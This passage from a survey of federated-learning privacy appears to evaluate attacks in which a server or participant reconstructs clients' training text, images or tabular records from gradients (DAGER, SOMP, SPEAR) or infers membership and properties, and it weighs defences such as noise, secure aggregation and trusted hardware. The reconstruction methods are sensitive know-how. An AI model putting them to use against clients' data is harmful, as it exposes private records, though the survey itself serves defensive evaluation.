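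Their own detector goes beyond inspecting the parameters. Before regular training, the client takes five trial steps on 128 of its examples and records the mean, spread and largest value of the parameters in vulnerable layers, along with some batch normalisation outputs. It flags the model if any of these changes abnormally, as measured by

Z = (current value − past mean) / past standard deviation

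The attack by Wen and colleagues produced scores of almost 100 billion, whereas an untampered model's scores stayed below 4,000. The check took less than a second, but it ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Wang and Li report detection results for this one attack only, and their main test of an untampered model used ordinary centralised training. These results don't support their claim to detect the "full spectrum" of known attacks.

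They also don't test an attacker who knows about the detector. Fowl and colleagues point out that a server could disguise identical rows by changing a few entries or adding harmless rows, and could leave the layer inactive until the round in which it attacks. Boenisch and colleagues add that a client can't prove that unusual weights didn't come from other clients' honest updates. But a client needs only a reasonable suspicion to skip a round, which weakens this objection. Disguises might also make the attacks less effective. The question will remain open until someone tests attacks and detectors that adapt to each other.

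### Who controls the client

Wang and Li show that a client could run a check, but not that real clients do. Phone users are unlikely to inspect a model themselves, so the app would have to do it. But the company that runs the server often writes the app too. A dishonest company could remove the check, or it could skip the tampering and have the app upload the raw data, which would be a more direct way to steal it.

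The attacks are more relevant when someone controls the server but not the client software. That could be a rogue employee, an intruder, or a customer of a platform that lets organisations train their own models on other people's devices. In the last case, which Fowl and colleagues have in mind, the customer chooses the architecture, so software that rejects unexpected layers is no protection. Hospitals that run their own training software are better protected, since they can agree on the architecture in advance and have their staff inspect each model.

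Evaluators can reasonably assume an honest server if the clients trust its operator and worry only that somebody might later steal the stored updates. But clients often use federated learning because they don't want to trust the server with their data. Boenisch and colleagues therefore regard a dishonest operator as the attacker that federated learning is supposed to stop. Evaluators who rule out this attacker as unrealistic are assuming part of the privacy they are meant to test.

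An operator that promises users privacy from itself needs safeguards it can't switch off. Differential privacy isn't such a safeguard if the server adds the noise, because a malicious server can read the updates before adding it. Clients can add noise themselves, but enough noise to protect each update tends to make the model much less accurate. The alternative is server software that outsiders can verify, as in Google's newer design.

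## Experiments on recovering text and tables

An honest-but-curious server can often recover text more reliably than photographs. A photograph could have almost any pixel values, so the server has to search for them, and it usually can't tell whether the result is right. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so the server can test every token on the list against the client's update. The best attacks recover dozens of short texts word for word this way, but they fail when the update is computed from too much text.

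### Testing words instead of guessing them

Early attacks on text used the same search as attacks on images. LAMP (Balunović et al., 2022) combines such a search with a language model to favour plausible sentences. When the original sentence was "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night", LAMP reconstructed it as "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night". When clients trained GPT-2, an older language model, LAMP recovered 73% of the words in single sentences of this kind but only 9% in batches of eight.

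Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, replaced the search with an exact test. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The first attention layer then multiplies the embeddings by a weight matrix W. Let X be a matrix with one row for each token in the client's batch, and let G contain the gradients of the error with respect to the layer's outputs. Then

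∂ℓ/∂W = XᵀG

Each column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the embeddings of the client's tokens. If the batch has b tokens and b is smaller than d, these columns span at most b of the d dimensions (the gradient has "low rank"). A random embedding almost certainly lies outside this span, but every embedding that the client used lies in it as long as G has full rank, which it normally does.

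Suppose each embedding has three numbers and the model's vocabulary has three words: "fever" is (1, 0, 1), "cough" is (0, 1, 1) and "rash" is (1, 1, 0). The client trains on "fever cough", and the server receives a gradient with the columns (2, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 0). The first column is twice "fever" plus "cough", and the second is "fever" minus "cough". The server doesn't have these formulas, but it can check that the third number in each column is the sum of the first two, so the same must be true of every vector in the columns' span. "Fever" and "cough" pass this test, but "rash" fails because 1 + 1 is not 0. If the client's text had also contained "rash", the columns could have spanned all three dimensions, and every word would have passed.

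The server runs this test for every token at every position. It then uses the second attention layer to put the tokens in order. In GPT-2 and most newer language models, this layer's input at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The server can therefore run "fever cough" through the first part of the model and check whether the result lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. If it does, the server adds a third token and checks again. In one batch of 32 texts with 391 tokens, the first test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second left only the 32 correct ones.

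### How much text fits

The model's width is the main limit on how much text can be recovered. Petrov and colleagues tested their attack on batches of film review snippets, most of them 10 to 27 words long. The table gives their results as ROUGE-1, the share of the original words that also appear in the reconstruction.

| Model | Width | 16 snippets | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100% | 98% | 3% | 0% |
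| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 100% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 4,096 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99.7% |

Larger models leak more, which may be surprising because modern models mostly resisted attack in the experiments on images. Training doesn't reduce leakage much. After two epochs of fine-tuning, GPT-2 still leaked 96% of the words in batches of 32. The attack also recovered a 512-token extract from a court judgment perfectly, though only in a single trial.

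BERT, an older model, is harder to attack because it reads text in both directions. Each position depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences instead of adding one token at a time. The attack recovered single snippets perfectly but only 37% of the words in batches of eight.

Petrov and colleagues say that practical batches almost always have fewer tokens than the model's width, which is true of their snippets but not of ordinary documents. A batch of 32 documents with 512 tokens each has 16,384 tokens, four times the width of Llama-2 7B.

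### Longer texts in larger batches

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, designed an attack for batches of longer texts, where there are many more candidates and DAGER tends to blend one text with another. Their attack has three stages:

1. It splits the first attention layer's gradient into the parts that belong to its separate "heads", and ranks tokens by how well they fit these parts and how consistently the heads agree. With batches of eight, it keeps the best 2,400 tokens.
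2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, favouring those that fit the second layer's gradient and read fluently.
3. It computes the gradient g_i of each candidate sentence and looks for a few sentences whose weighted sum matches the client's gradient g:

g ≈ Σ α_i g_i

The third stage works by repeated subtraction. Suppose the client's gradient is (3, 1, 0) and three candidates have gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first candidate fits best, and subtracting three times its gradient leaves (0, 1, 0). The second candidate's gradient matches what is left, so the server discards the third. Removing this stage worsened Li and Li's results more than removing any other component.

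Li and Li tested SOMP on full film reviews, cut off at 512 tokens, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. From batches of eight, SOMP recovered 88% of the words, as measured by ROUGE-1, compared with 69% for DAGER. ROUGE-1 scores tend to be high for long texts because such texts share many common words. On ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, SOMP scored 74% and DAGER 39%. SOMP also worked in German, Chinese, Italian and French, and Li and Li report that it still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

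The attack needs little compute. For batches of 16 long reviews and GPT-2, it took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, depending on how many candidates it kept.

The comparison with DAGER is harder to trust. Li and Li re-implemented DAGER, and with GPT-2 their version recovered 68% of the words in a batch of eight long reviews. If these reviews were close to the 512-token limit, the number of tokens in the batch was about five times GPT-2's width, and the original DAGER failed with less text. Li and Li don't explain the discrepancy. They also report many of the same figures as ROUGE-2 in one table and as ROUGE-L, a different measure, in another.

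### Why local steps hide so little

Both teams tested their attacks with FedAvg, using GPT-2 and the short review snippets. Petrov and colleagues gave the client 16 snippets and used mini-batches of four, so ten epochs took 40 local steps. Li and Li used the same settings but don't state how many snippets the client had. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores.

| Local epochs | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
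| 2 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| 20 | 96.0% | 95.7% |

For comparison, two local steps were enough to defeat the pixel search that Du and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. That search has to reproduce the whole update, whereas DAGER only needs to know which embeddings the update is made of. If G_t is the matrix G at local step t and η is the learning rate, the total change in the first attention layer is

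W_0 − W_T = η Σ XᵀG_t = Xᵀ(η Σ G_t)

The local steps change the weights in the sum, but X stays the same, so the client's tokens still pass the test. This also holds with mini-batches, because a token absent from a step has a weight of zero in that step.

This is strictly true only for the first layer, and only if the client doesn't also train the embeddings. The inputs to the second layer shift as the model learns, which makes it harder to put the tokens in order, and larger steps cause larger shifts. When Petrov and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, the share of words recovered after ten epochs fell from 95% to 84%.

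FedAvg can change how much data goes into an update. Every text the client uses adds tokens to the same sum, whether the client processes its texts in one step or in hundreds. If a snippet has about 25 tokens, a client with 600 snippets has 15,000 tokens, far too many for exact recovery even with Llama-2 7B. The results above are therefore good evidence that local steps alone don't protect a client with very little text, but they don't show that an attacker could recover the text of a typical company or hospital.

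### Exact recovery without a list of candidates

Pixels and blood pressure readings don't come from a short list, so the server can't test them one by one. The span of the gradient still contains the client's examples, but it also contains every linear combination of them. The *SPEAR* attack uses ReLU to tell the examples from the combinations. In an untrained network, each example activates only about half of the neurons in a fully connected layer and contributes zero to the gradients of the others. A combination of several examples has far fewer of these zeros.

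For a batch of b examples, the server splits the gradient into a product LR, where L has one row per neuron and b columns. It picks b − 1 neurons at random and finds a vector q that makes Lq zero for all of them. If one of the examples activated none of these neurons, Lq gives that example's contributions to every neuron, up to scale, and about half of the values are zero. Otherwise, Lq mixes contributions from several examples and has few zeros, so the server discards it. Once the server has a correct q for each of the b examples, it can calculate the examples exactly.

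The right neurons are hard to find because the chance that an example activates none of the b − 1 chosen neurons halves with each example added to the batch. By the paper's formula, the server needs about 180,000 guesses for a batch of 16, 80 million for 25 and more than 10³⁰ for 100. With a layer of only 200 neurons, the attack recovered 99% of batches of 20 images but 63% of batches of 24, because it stopped after two billion guesses.

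*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random guesses with an optimisation that looks directly for weights that produce many zeros:

minimise ‖Lq‖₁ subject to ‖q‖₂ = 1

Here ‖Lq‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in Lq, which tends to be low when many entries are zero. The restriction on the length of q rules out the useless solution of setting all the weights to zero. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 batches that this method recovered almost perfectly.

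| Neurons in the layer | Images per batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

The layer's width, rather than computing time, is now the main limit. The limit isn't sharp. A different optimiser raised the last figure from 7% to 77%, although it did worse on the smaller networks.

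Both attacks also work after local training, which shows that the contrast between text and images above comes from the method and the layer it attacks. *SPEAR* recovered 90% of batches of 20 images after 50 local steps. *SPEAR++* recovered 92% of batches of 150 after 75 steps, though by a much looser standard (25 dB instead of 90 dB). The attacks still work because the examples don't change from step to step and the same neurons tend to stay inactive. *SPEAR* also worked on models trained in advance. In a test with batches of ten digits, it often needed fewer guesses on a trained network than on an untrained one.

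*SPEAR* is less useful against convolutional image models. When it attacked a fully connected layer near the end of VGG16, an older convolutional model, it recovered the layer's inputs almost perfectly, but the server then had to search for images that would produce those inputs. The images it found had an average LPIPS of 0.36, far above Du and colleagues' limit of 0.1.

### Tables

Networks for tabular data are a more natural target, because many of them begin with fully connected layers. A row may hold a patient's age, diagnosis and insurance type, so the server has to recover numbers and categories together. *TabLeak* (2022) made it possible to search for both at once by treating each choice of category as a set of adjustable probabilities. It also combined several reconstructions to reduce random errors.

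*SPEAR* calculates the rows directly, so it doesn't need such a search. On US census records in batches of 16, it recovered all the categories correctly, while TabLeak recovered 97%. The average error in the numerical columns was 20 for SPEAR and 4,923 for TabLeak, but these averages mix columns with very different scales, so they don't show how far off a person's age would be. SPEAR can also confirm its result by checking that the recovered rows produce the client's gradient. The server doesn't need to tamper with the model for this, whereas it does in the attack by Diana and colleagues.

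The evidence still covers only one dataset, small batches and one kind of network. Many organisations use decision trees for tabular data, and neither attack applies to those.

### Fine-tuning small added parts

Organisations that fine-tune a large language model often leave its original parameters unchanged and train only small additions. Clients then send much smaller updates, which reduces what a server can learn but doesn't always prevent it from recovering text.

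Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + AB. The client trains only A, which is d × r, and B, which is r × d. The gradient of A is again made up of the embeddings of the client's tokens, so DAGER can use it. But this gradient has only r columns, so DAGER works only if the batch has fewer than r tokens, instead of fewer than d.

Petrov and colleagues recovered about 95% of the words from a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and r = 256. They first had to train it for three epochs, because B normally starts at zero, which makes A's first gradient zero. They call a rank of 256 standard for Llama-2, but *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives a typical range of 1 to 64. At r = 64, the limit is two or three review snippets, and at r = 8 it is a fragment of a sentence. A low rank is thus considerable protection against DAGER, though Sami and colleagues get around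 it with a server that tampers with the model before fine-tuning.

Other systems add adapters, which are small networks that pass their input through a narrow layer. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attack an adapter placed directly after the embeddings. They use its gradient to identify which tokens the client used. They assemble these into sentences, discard ungrammatical or implausible ones, and check the rest against the gradient of a later adapter.

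With Qwen2.5-7B, the attack recovered every word from batches of up to 128 texts in three datasets. With GPT-2 Large, it was nearly perfect for batches of 32, but recovered nothing from batches of 64 in the two datasets with longer sentences. Adapter width explains this difference better than GPT-2's one-directional processing, which Chen, Luo and colleagues suggest may be to blame. The width limits how many different tokens the attack can identify, and Qwen's adapter is wider. One-directional processing seems an unlikely cause, since Qwen also processes text in one direction.

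In these tests the adapter's narrow layer was half as wide as the model, which favors the attacker, and narrower adapters leaked less. The attack also requires an adapter in that position and doesn't directly apply to LoRA, despite the broad claims in the paper's abstract.

### Many clients and added noise

None of these papers tests an update summed over several clients, but with FedSGD such a sum is equivalent to the gradient of one large batch. Five clients with 16 snippets each would have about 2,000 tokens in total, well within the limit for Llama-2 7B, but a hundred such clients would have 40,000, far above it. Secure aggregation should therefore stop exact recovery in a large cross-device system, but perhaps not among a few organisations that use small batches.

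Random noise also weakens the attacks on text. It fills all d dimensions of the gradient, so no token fits the span exactly any more. Both teams tested this with GPT-2 and a single review snippet.

| Standard deviation of the noise | DAGER, ROUGE-1 | SOMP, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 74% | 78% |
| 0.00005 | 47% | 56% |
| 0.0001 | 21% | 27% |
| 0.0005 | 6% | 10% |

Petrov and colleagues stopped at 0.0005 because noise of 0.001 or more lowered the model's accuracy from over 87% to below 80%. Noise that mostly defeats the attack may therefore cause only an acceptable loss of accuracy. But the results are preliminary, and a better attack could recover more from the same gradients. The noise also doesn't amount to differential privacy, since neither team clipped the gradients or calculated ε.

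Chen, Luo and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that noise strong enough to stop their attack makes the model unusable. But they tested no noise multipliers between 0.01, which had no effect on the attack, and 1.5, which reduced its success to 17% or less. A value in between could weaken the attack enough to be useful while keeping the model usable.

Noise protects less well against *SPEAR*. Even with noise about as large as a typical gradient entry, *SPEAR* recovered images at about 29 dB, roughly the quality that an older search-based attack achieved without noise. Clipping had no effect, because it only changes the weight of each example in the sum.

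### Models that nobody has attacked in these experiments

The text experiments mostly use models that classify short English sentences, for example as positive or negative reviews. Petrov and colleagues also tested next-word prediction and recovered over 99% of the words from batches of up to 32 snippets, so that task doesn't seem to offer protection. But they used a transformer, and none of these papers tests an attack on a recurrent network, a gap Wainakh and colleagues had already noted.

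The papers also don't cover models for recommendation, ranking or speech recognition, so experiments are needed to find out how much these leak. Recommender systems may be as exposed as language models, because they also turn items from a fixed catalogue into embeddings, and a server could presumably test each film or product in the same way. The same may be true of ranking models that represent products or web pages this way. Speech is different because a recording has no list of possible values to check, and speech models often begin with convolutional layers, to which SPEAR doesn't directly apply.

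## Experiments on inferring who or what was in the training data

An attacker who can't reconstruct a record may still find out that it was in the training data, or that a client's photographs show a particular person. Any participant can carry out some of these attacks, because they require only successive versions of the shared model. Most published successes come from groups of two to five participants, and accuracy falls as the group grows.

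### Recognising a record the model has seen

Training reduces a model's error on the records it trains on, so the model usually makes more confident predictions for those records than for similar ones outside the training data. Training also pushes the gradient for each of those records towards zero. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, based a membership inference attack on both effects. For each of several saved versions of the model, the attacker computes the candidate record's loss (the model's error on it), its gradient and the outputs of the model's layers. A second neural network uses these to estimate the probability that the record was in the training data.

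An attacker can also provoke a clearer reaction. Before sending an update, the attacker changes the model so that its error on the candidate record x increases:

w ← w + γ ∇ℓ(w; x)

Here γ sets the size of the change. If another participant holds x, that participant's training quickly reverses the change; otherwise, the gradient for x keeps growing as the attacker repeats the step. A malicious server can also isolate one participant by withholding everyone else's updates, so that the participant's records leave a stronger trace in its model.

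Nasr and colleagues tested these attacks with four participants and equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the attacker's accuracy.

| Data and model | Server, only observing | Server, isolating and raising the error | Participant, only observing | Participant, raising the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
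| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Texas100, hospital records | 66.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Purchase100, shopping records | 72.4% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

The attacker had a large advantage. It already knew half as many training records as each participant held, and it used them to train the second network. This knowledge may not be essential. When Nasr and colleagues attacked finished DenseNet models, attack accuracy was 74.3% with it and 71.2% without it.

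The server's attack was more accurate when it observed training for longer. Its accuracy was 57.4% when it observed AlexNet only during the first 25 epochs, and 85.1% when it observed at intervals up to epoch 300. A phone rarely takes part in training often enough for a server to observe it this way.

An ordinary participant sees only the combined update, so each additional participant makes the others' records a little harder to identify. On AlexNet, an attacking participant's accuracy was 89.0% with two participants, 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. (The paper gives both 73.1% and 76.7% for four participants, without explaining the difference.) Nasr and colleagues tested no larger groups. The participants' images also overlapped, which probably slowed the decline, since one image could influence several updates.

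### Properties the model was never meant to learn

Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that a participant can infer facts about other participants' training data that are unrelated to the model's task. Suppose two companies train a model to recognise gender, and one wants to know whether the other's photographs show people in sunglasses. It collects photographs with and without sunglasses, computes gradients for both kinds on each version of the shared model, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets of gradients apart. It then subtracts its own contribution from the latest change in the shared model and runs the classifier on the remainder, which comes from the other company.

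Melis and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that the attacker gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the sunglasses test, the AUC was 1.0, although sunglasses were almost uncorrelated with gender. This seems to be because the early layers of a network separate images by many features, whether or not the task requires them.

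The set-up made the property easy to find because it had only two participants, each update came from a single batch, and half of the target's batches contained only people with the property. The attack still worked for at least some properties when the batches were more mixed. When photographs of a particular person made up half a batch, the AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five people tested.

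The AUC on face photographs was still about 0.8 with 12 participants but declined as more were added. For some authors of online reviews, it stayed high even with 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words.

Melis and colleagues also tested FedAvg, in groups of three and five participants. Photographs of one person made up 80% of one participant's data, and only the attacker also had photographs of that person. The attacker detected two of the four people tested. In another test, the attacker could tell when a participant with photographs of a certain person joined the training. This is a realistic concern for a small group of organisations, where the other members know who has just joined.

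In a larger group, the attacker may learn that somebody has the property but not who. The attacker also needs suitable examples, which are easy to find for sunglasses but harder for a private individual's face.

Simple defences did little. When participants shared only 10% of their gradient entries, the AUC for inferring which region a text's author came from fell from 0.93 to 0.84. Differential privacy for individual records wouldn't solve the problem either, because thousands of records can share a property. Applying it to each participant's whole dataset would limit the attack, but in Melis and colleagues' test, with up to 30 participants, the noise was too strong for the model to learn.

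### Typical images of a class

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an attack in which one participant tries to find out what another participant's data look like. The attacker trains an image generator until the shared model confidently assigns its images to the victim's class. The attacker then trains on these images under a false label. The victim's next update has to help the model distinguish the real images from the fakes, so it reveals finer details of the real ones.

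In one test by Hitaj and colleagues, 40 honest participants each held photographs of one person's face, and an attacker with no data generated a recognisable likeness of a victim. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker uses only the shared model. The researchers concluded that federated learning was "fundamentally broken".

That conclusion depends on the uneven data split noted earlier. Each class contained photographs of only one person's face, so a typical image of the class necessarily resembled the victim's photographs. When Melis and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on a gender classifier, the attack generated a generic female face, which doesn't show whether any particular woman was in the data. They point out there is no evidence the method can distinguish a training image from another image of the same class.

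The attack doesn't always need the long run of rounds that *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* lists as a requirement. Hitaj and colleagues show clear digits after 50 epochs per participant, but Zhu and colleagues obtained recognisable 3s after three rounds with 10 clients. With 100 clients, the images were worse but still recognisable. The attack failed on CIFAR-10, although Zhu and colleagues hadn't tuned it for those images.

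The recognisable digits are an exception to Zhu and colleagues' reassuring overall conclusion. They dismiss this attack partly because it needs an extra output for the false label, which a client can't add to the model. This rules out the full attack if the server fixes the list of classes, but Hitaj and colleagues also generated digits without the false label, though less clearly. A better reason not to worry is that a typical 3 reveals little about anyone when many clients have 3s. Zhu and colleagues left out membership inference, so their study isn't evidence that membership is hard to infer.

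### Why 90% accuracy can mean almost nothing

Most of the membership results above come from tests in which half of the candidates were members. In practice, members may be rare. Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, and the attack flags 90% of the members and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 100,800 people, of whom only 900, or about 0.9%, were members.

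| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 non-members | 99,900 | 899,100 |

The attacker flags 100,800 people, and only 900 of them (0.9%) are members. In a balanced test, the same attack would have an accuracy of 90%. In general, if π is the share of candidates who are members, TPR the true-positive rate (the share of members flagged) and FPR the false-positive rate (the share of non-members flagged), the share of flagged people who are members is

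π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The relevant π depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular patient is in the training data would be 90% sure after a positive result. The low figure applies to an attacker who searches a large population.

For such a search, a low false-positive rate matters much more than a high true-positive rate. Among 1,000 members and a million non-members, an attack that catches 10% of members and flags 0.001% of non-members would flag about 100 members and 10 non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

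An attack that flags every record on which the model's error is low illustrates the problem. Its balanced accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model was 60%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest error, only 48% were members. The attack was good at recognising images that were not in the training data, which is rarely a threat to anyone.

AUC can mislead in the same way, because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those far too high for an attack to be useful. An attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of about 0.5, even though it completely breaches those members' privacy.

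Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, allows for the fact that some records are easy to classify whether or not the model has trained on them. The attacker trains many imitation models, some with the candidate record and some without, and records the probability p that each assigns to the correct answer. The transformation log(p / (1 − p)) gives scores that roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker then compares how likely the real model's score is under each distribution:

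Λ = Pr(score | trained with the record) / Pr(score | trained without it)

Suppose the scores average 4 with the record and 2 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the real model gives the correct answer a probability of 98.9%, its score is 4.5, which is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. For an easy record that averages 4.5 either way, the same score would not help determine whether it was used.

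At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that researchers still widely consider it the best membership inference attack at these rates. It needs only the finished model's outputs, so the attacker doesn't have to take part in training. But training the imitation models requires data similar to the target's training data and a lot of computing, especially if the target is a large language model.

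### Membership in federated language models

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, avoid imitation models by using the algebra behind exact text recovery. Their attack, ProjRes, assumes an honest-but-curious server that already has a candidate text and wants to know whether a client used it in the current round. The server runs the text through the model up to a layer that the client trains. It then projects the resulting vector f onto the span of that layer's gradient and measures what is left over:

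r = ‖f − projection of f‖₁

If the client used the text, r should be close to zero. In the earlier three-word example, "fever" lies in the span, so r is 0, while "rash" leaves a remainder of (0.67, 0.67, −0.67), so r is 2.

Deng and colleagues tested ProjRes on four language models with 30 clients, FedSGD and batches of 16 texts. Its AUC was 1.0 for every model on two datasets of short texts. The AUC was 0.88 to 0.94 on a third dataset, whose texts varied more in length, and 0.73 to 0.87 on long film reviews, which contain too many tokens for the test to separate reliably. FedMIA, an earlier attack that compares the target's update with those of other clients, scored between 0.49 and 0.75. The comparison favours ProjRes because FedMIA relies on several rounds and the attacker had only one in this setting.

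These are the strongest results here for membership in language models, but they don't establish how reliable ProjRes would be in a large search. Each test used only 100 members and 100 non-members. In one test, ProjRes identified every member with no false positives, but with only 100 non-members, that result is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. At a 3% rate, a search for 1,000 members among a million candidates would produce about 30,000 false positives. The algebra suggests a much lower rate for short texts, which a test with many more non-members could confirm.

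The number of clients made no difference, because the server saw each client's gradient separately. Deng and colleagues left out secure aggregation, which they consider too costly. With it, 30 clients with 16 texts each would look like one batch of 480. In their batch-size test on a 14-billion-parameter model with adapters, the AUC fell from 1.0 for batches of up to 64 to 0.77 for batches of 512. With LoRA, it was still 0.96, but the added matrices had a rank of about 2,560, far above the usual range. (The exact values for large batches are doubtful, because the results for 384 and 512 texts reappear unchanged for 640 and 786 in all five configurations.)

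The abstract also states that ProjRes remains effective under strong differential privacy, but the paper's results contradict this. With a noise level of 0.1 or more, the attack's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.58, close to guessing. That much noise also ruined the model; at 0.1, its accuracy fell from about 91% to 51%. At 0.01, the model's accuracy was 84% and the attack's AUC was 0.86 for batches of 16. Deng and colleagues tested no noise levels between 0.01 and 0.1.

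Pruning worked better than the paper suggests. Dropping 90% of the gradient's entries reduced the attack's AUC for batches of 16 to 0.55 and lowered the model's accuracy by less than two points. It failed for single texts, where the AUC was still 0.95. Because AUC is an average, the server could also identify a few texts with confidence even when the AUC is close to that of random guessing.

### Planting records to measure leakage

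A developer can measure leakage by planting artificial records, often called canaries, in the training data. Melis and colleagues describe an early example in which researchers inserted sequences of digits into text and later extracted them from the trained language model. For a membership audit, the developer creates many such records, plants a random selection and withholds the rest. After training, the developer runs an attack to tell the two groups apart and checks the results against the list of planted records. The false-positive rate is the share of withheld records that the attack labels as planted. Withheld records add no computation to training, so the developer can create enough of them to measure very low false-positive rates.

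The result can disprove a claimed privacy guarantee. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, no attack can have a true-positive rate above e^ε · FPR + δ, so

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attack flags 200 of 1,000 planted records and 10 of 10,000 withheld ones. If we ignore δ and chance variation, ε must be at least ln(0.2 / 0.001) = 5.3. A developer who claimed an ε of 1 has made a mistake, because that guarantee would allow the attack to catch only about 3 of the 1,000 planted records at the same false positive rate. If the guarantee covers each user's whole dataset, the auditor has to plant simulated clients instead of single records.

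A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, since a better attack might succeed. Planted records are deliberately unusual, and models tend to memorise unusual records more easily, so an audit that uses them may show more leakage than a typical user would suffer. This makes it a good test for the people most at risk, whose own records may be unusual too. Carlini and colleagues point out that planting records also means changing the training process, which is why most developers run a membership inference attack on the finished model instead. How informative that test is depends on choosing a strong attack and reporting its success at a low false-positive rate.

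## What is known from deployed systems

Google has published the main settings of 20 models for its Gboard keyboard, so researchers can compare the experiments with a large working system. The comparison is fairly reassuring about poisoning, but less so about what Google could see on its own server in 2023.

### Google's keyboard in 2023

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models that suggest the next word or rank the possible words as somebody types. Each is a small recurrent network with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters and serves one language in one country. Google first trains each model on public web pages, then continues the training on users' phones.

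At least 6,500 phones take part in each round. Each phone trains on its own data once, in batches, and sends only the total change to the model. A timer then keeps the phone out of training for two to six days. The table shows five of the next-word models.

| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds one phone could have joined | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 |
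| English, UK | 2.4 million | 980 | 4 | 0.48 |
| English, India | 7.7 million | 1,290 | 6 | 1.14 |
| English, US (with secure aggregation) | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 |

The last column measures differential privacy on a different scale from ε, and lower values mean a stronger guarantee. Xu and colleagues also give ε for the seven word-ranking models, and it ranges from 5.1 to 9.6. One phone's data could therefore make an outcome at most about 170 times as likely at the lowest ε and 14,000 times as likely at the highest. This is a weak guarantee, but it covers the worst case, and the real leakage may be much smaller.

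According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google released the first Gboard model with a differential privacy guarantee, a Spanish model, in February 2022. By 2023, Google required differential privacy for all new Gboard language models.

### How these settings affect an attacker

The poisoning experiments described earlier mostly used 10 to 100 clients per round. With 6,500 clients per round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of the phones takes part in about 48% of rounds, but usually with a single phone. The server gives every phone equal weight, so the attacker gains nothing by lying about the number of examples a phone has.

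For the British model, Xu and colleagues chose a clipping threshold of 5, so one phone can shift the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. This is less than the typical noise the server adds to each parameter (7 × 5/6,500, or about 0.005). But the noise doesn't stop a persistent attacker, because it tends to cancel out over many rounds while shifts in the same direction add up.

In the published algorithm, the phone clips its own update and runs the timer. A hacked phone could skip the clipping and ignore the timer unless the server makes its own checks, and secure aggregation would prevent the server from checking the clipping.

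The limit on participation also rules out privacy attacks that need a dozen or more rounds from the same client, because no phone could join more than eight rounds of any of the 20 training runs.

However, Google's server added the noise itself, so differential privacy protected users only from people who saw the finished model. Google used secure aggregation for only two models, US English and Spanish, and Xu and colleagues found that it made training notably slower. For the others, the server received each phone's update separately and could in principle have worked out the words a user had typed, as Bonawitz and colleagues warned in 2016. Xu and colleagues' software avoids storing updates without noise, but users had to trust Google to run it.

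### Hardware that outsiders can check

Google's newer design replaces much of that trust with a technical check. It relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a server's processor. The server's operator can't normally read the data inside, and the hardware can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

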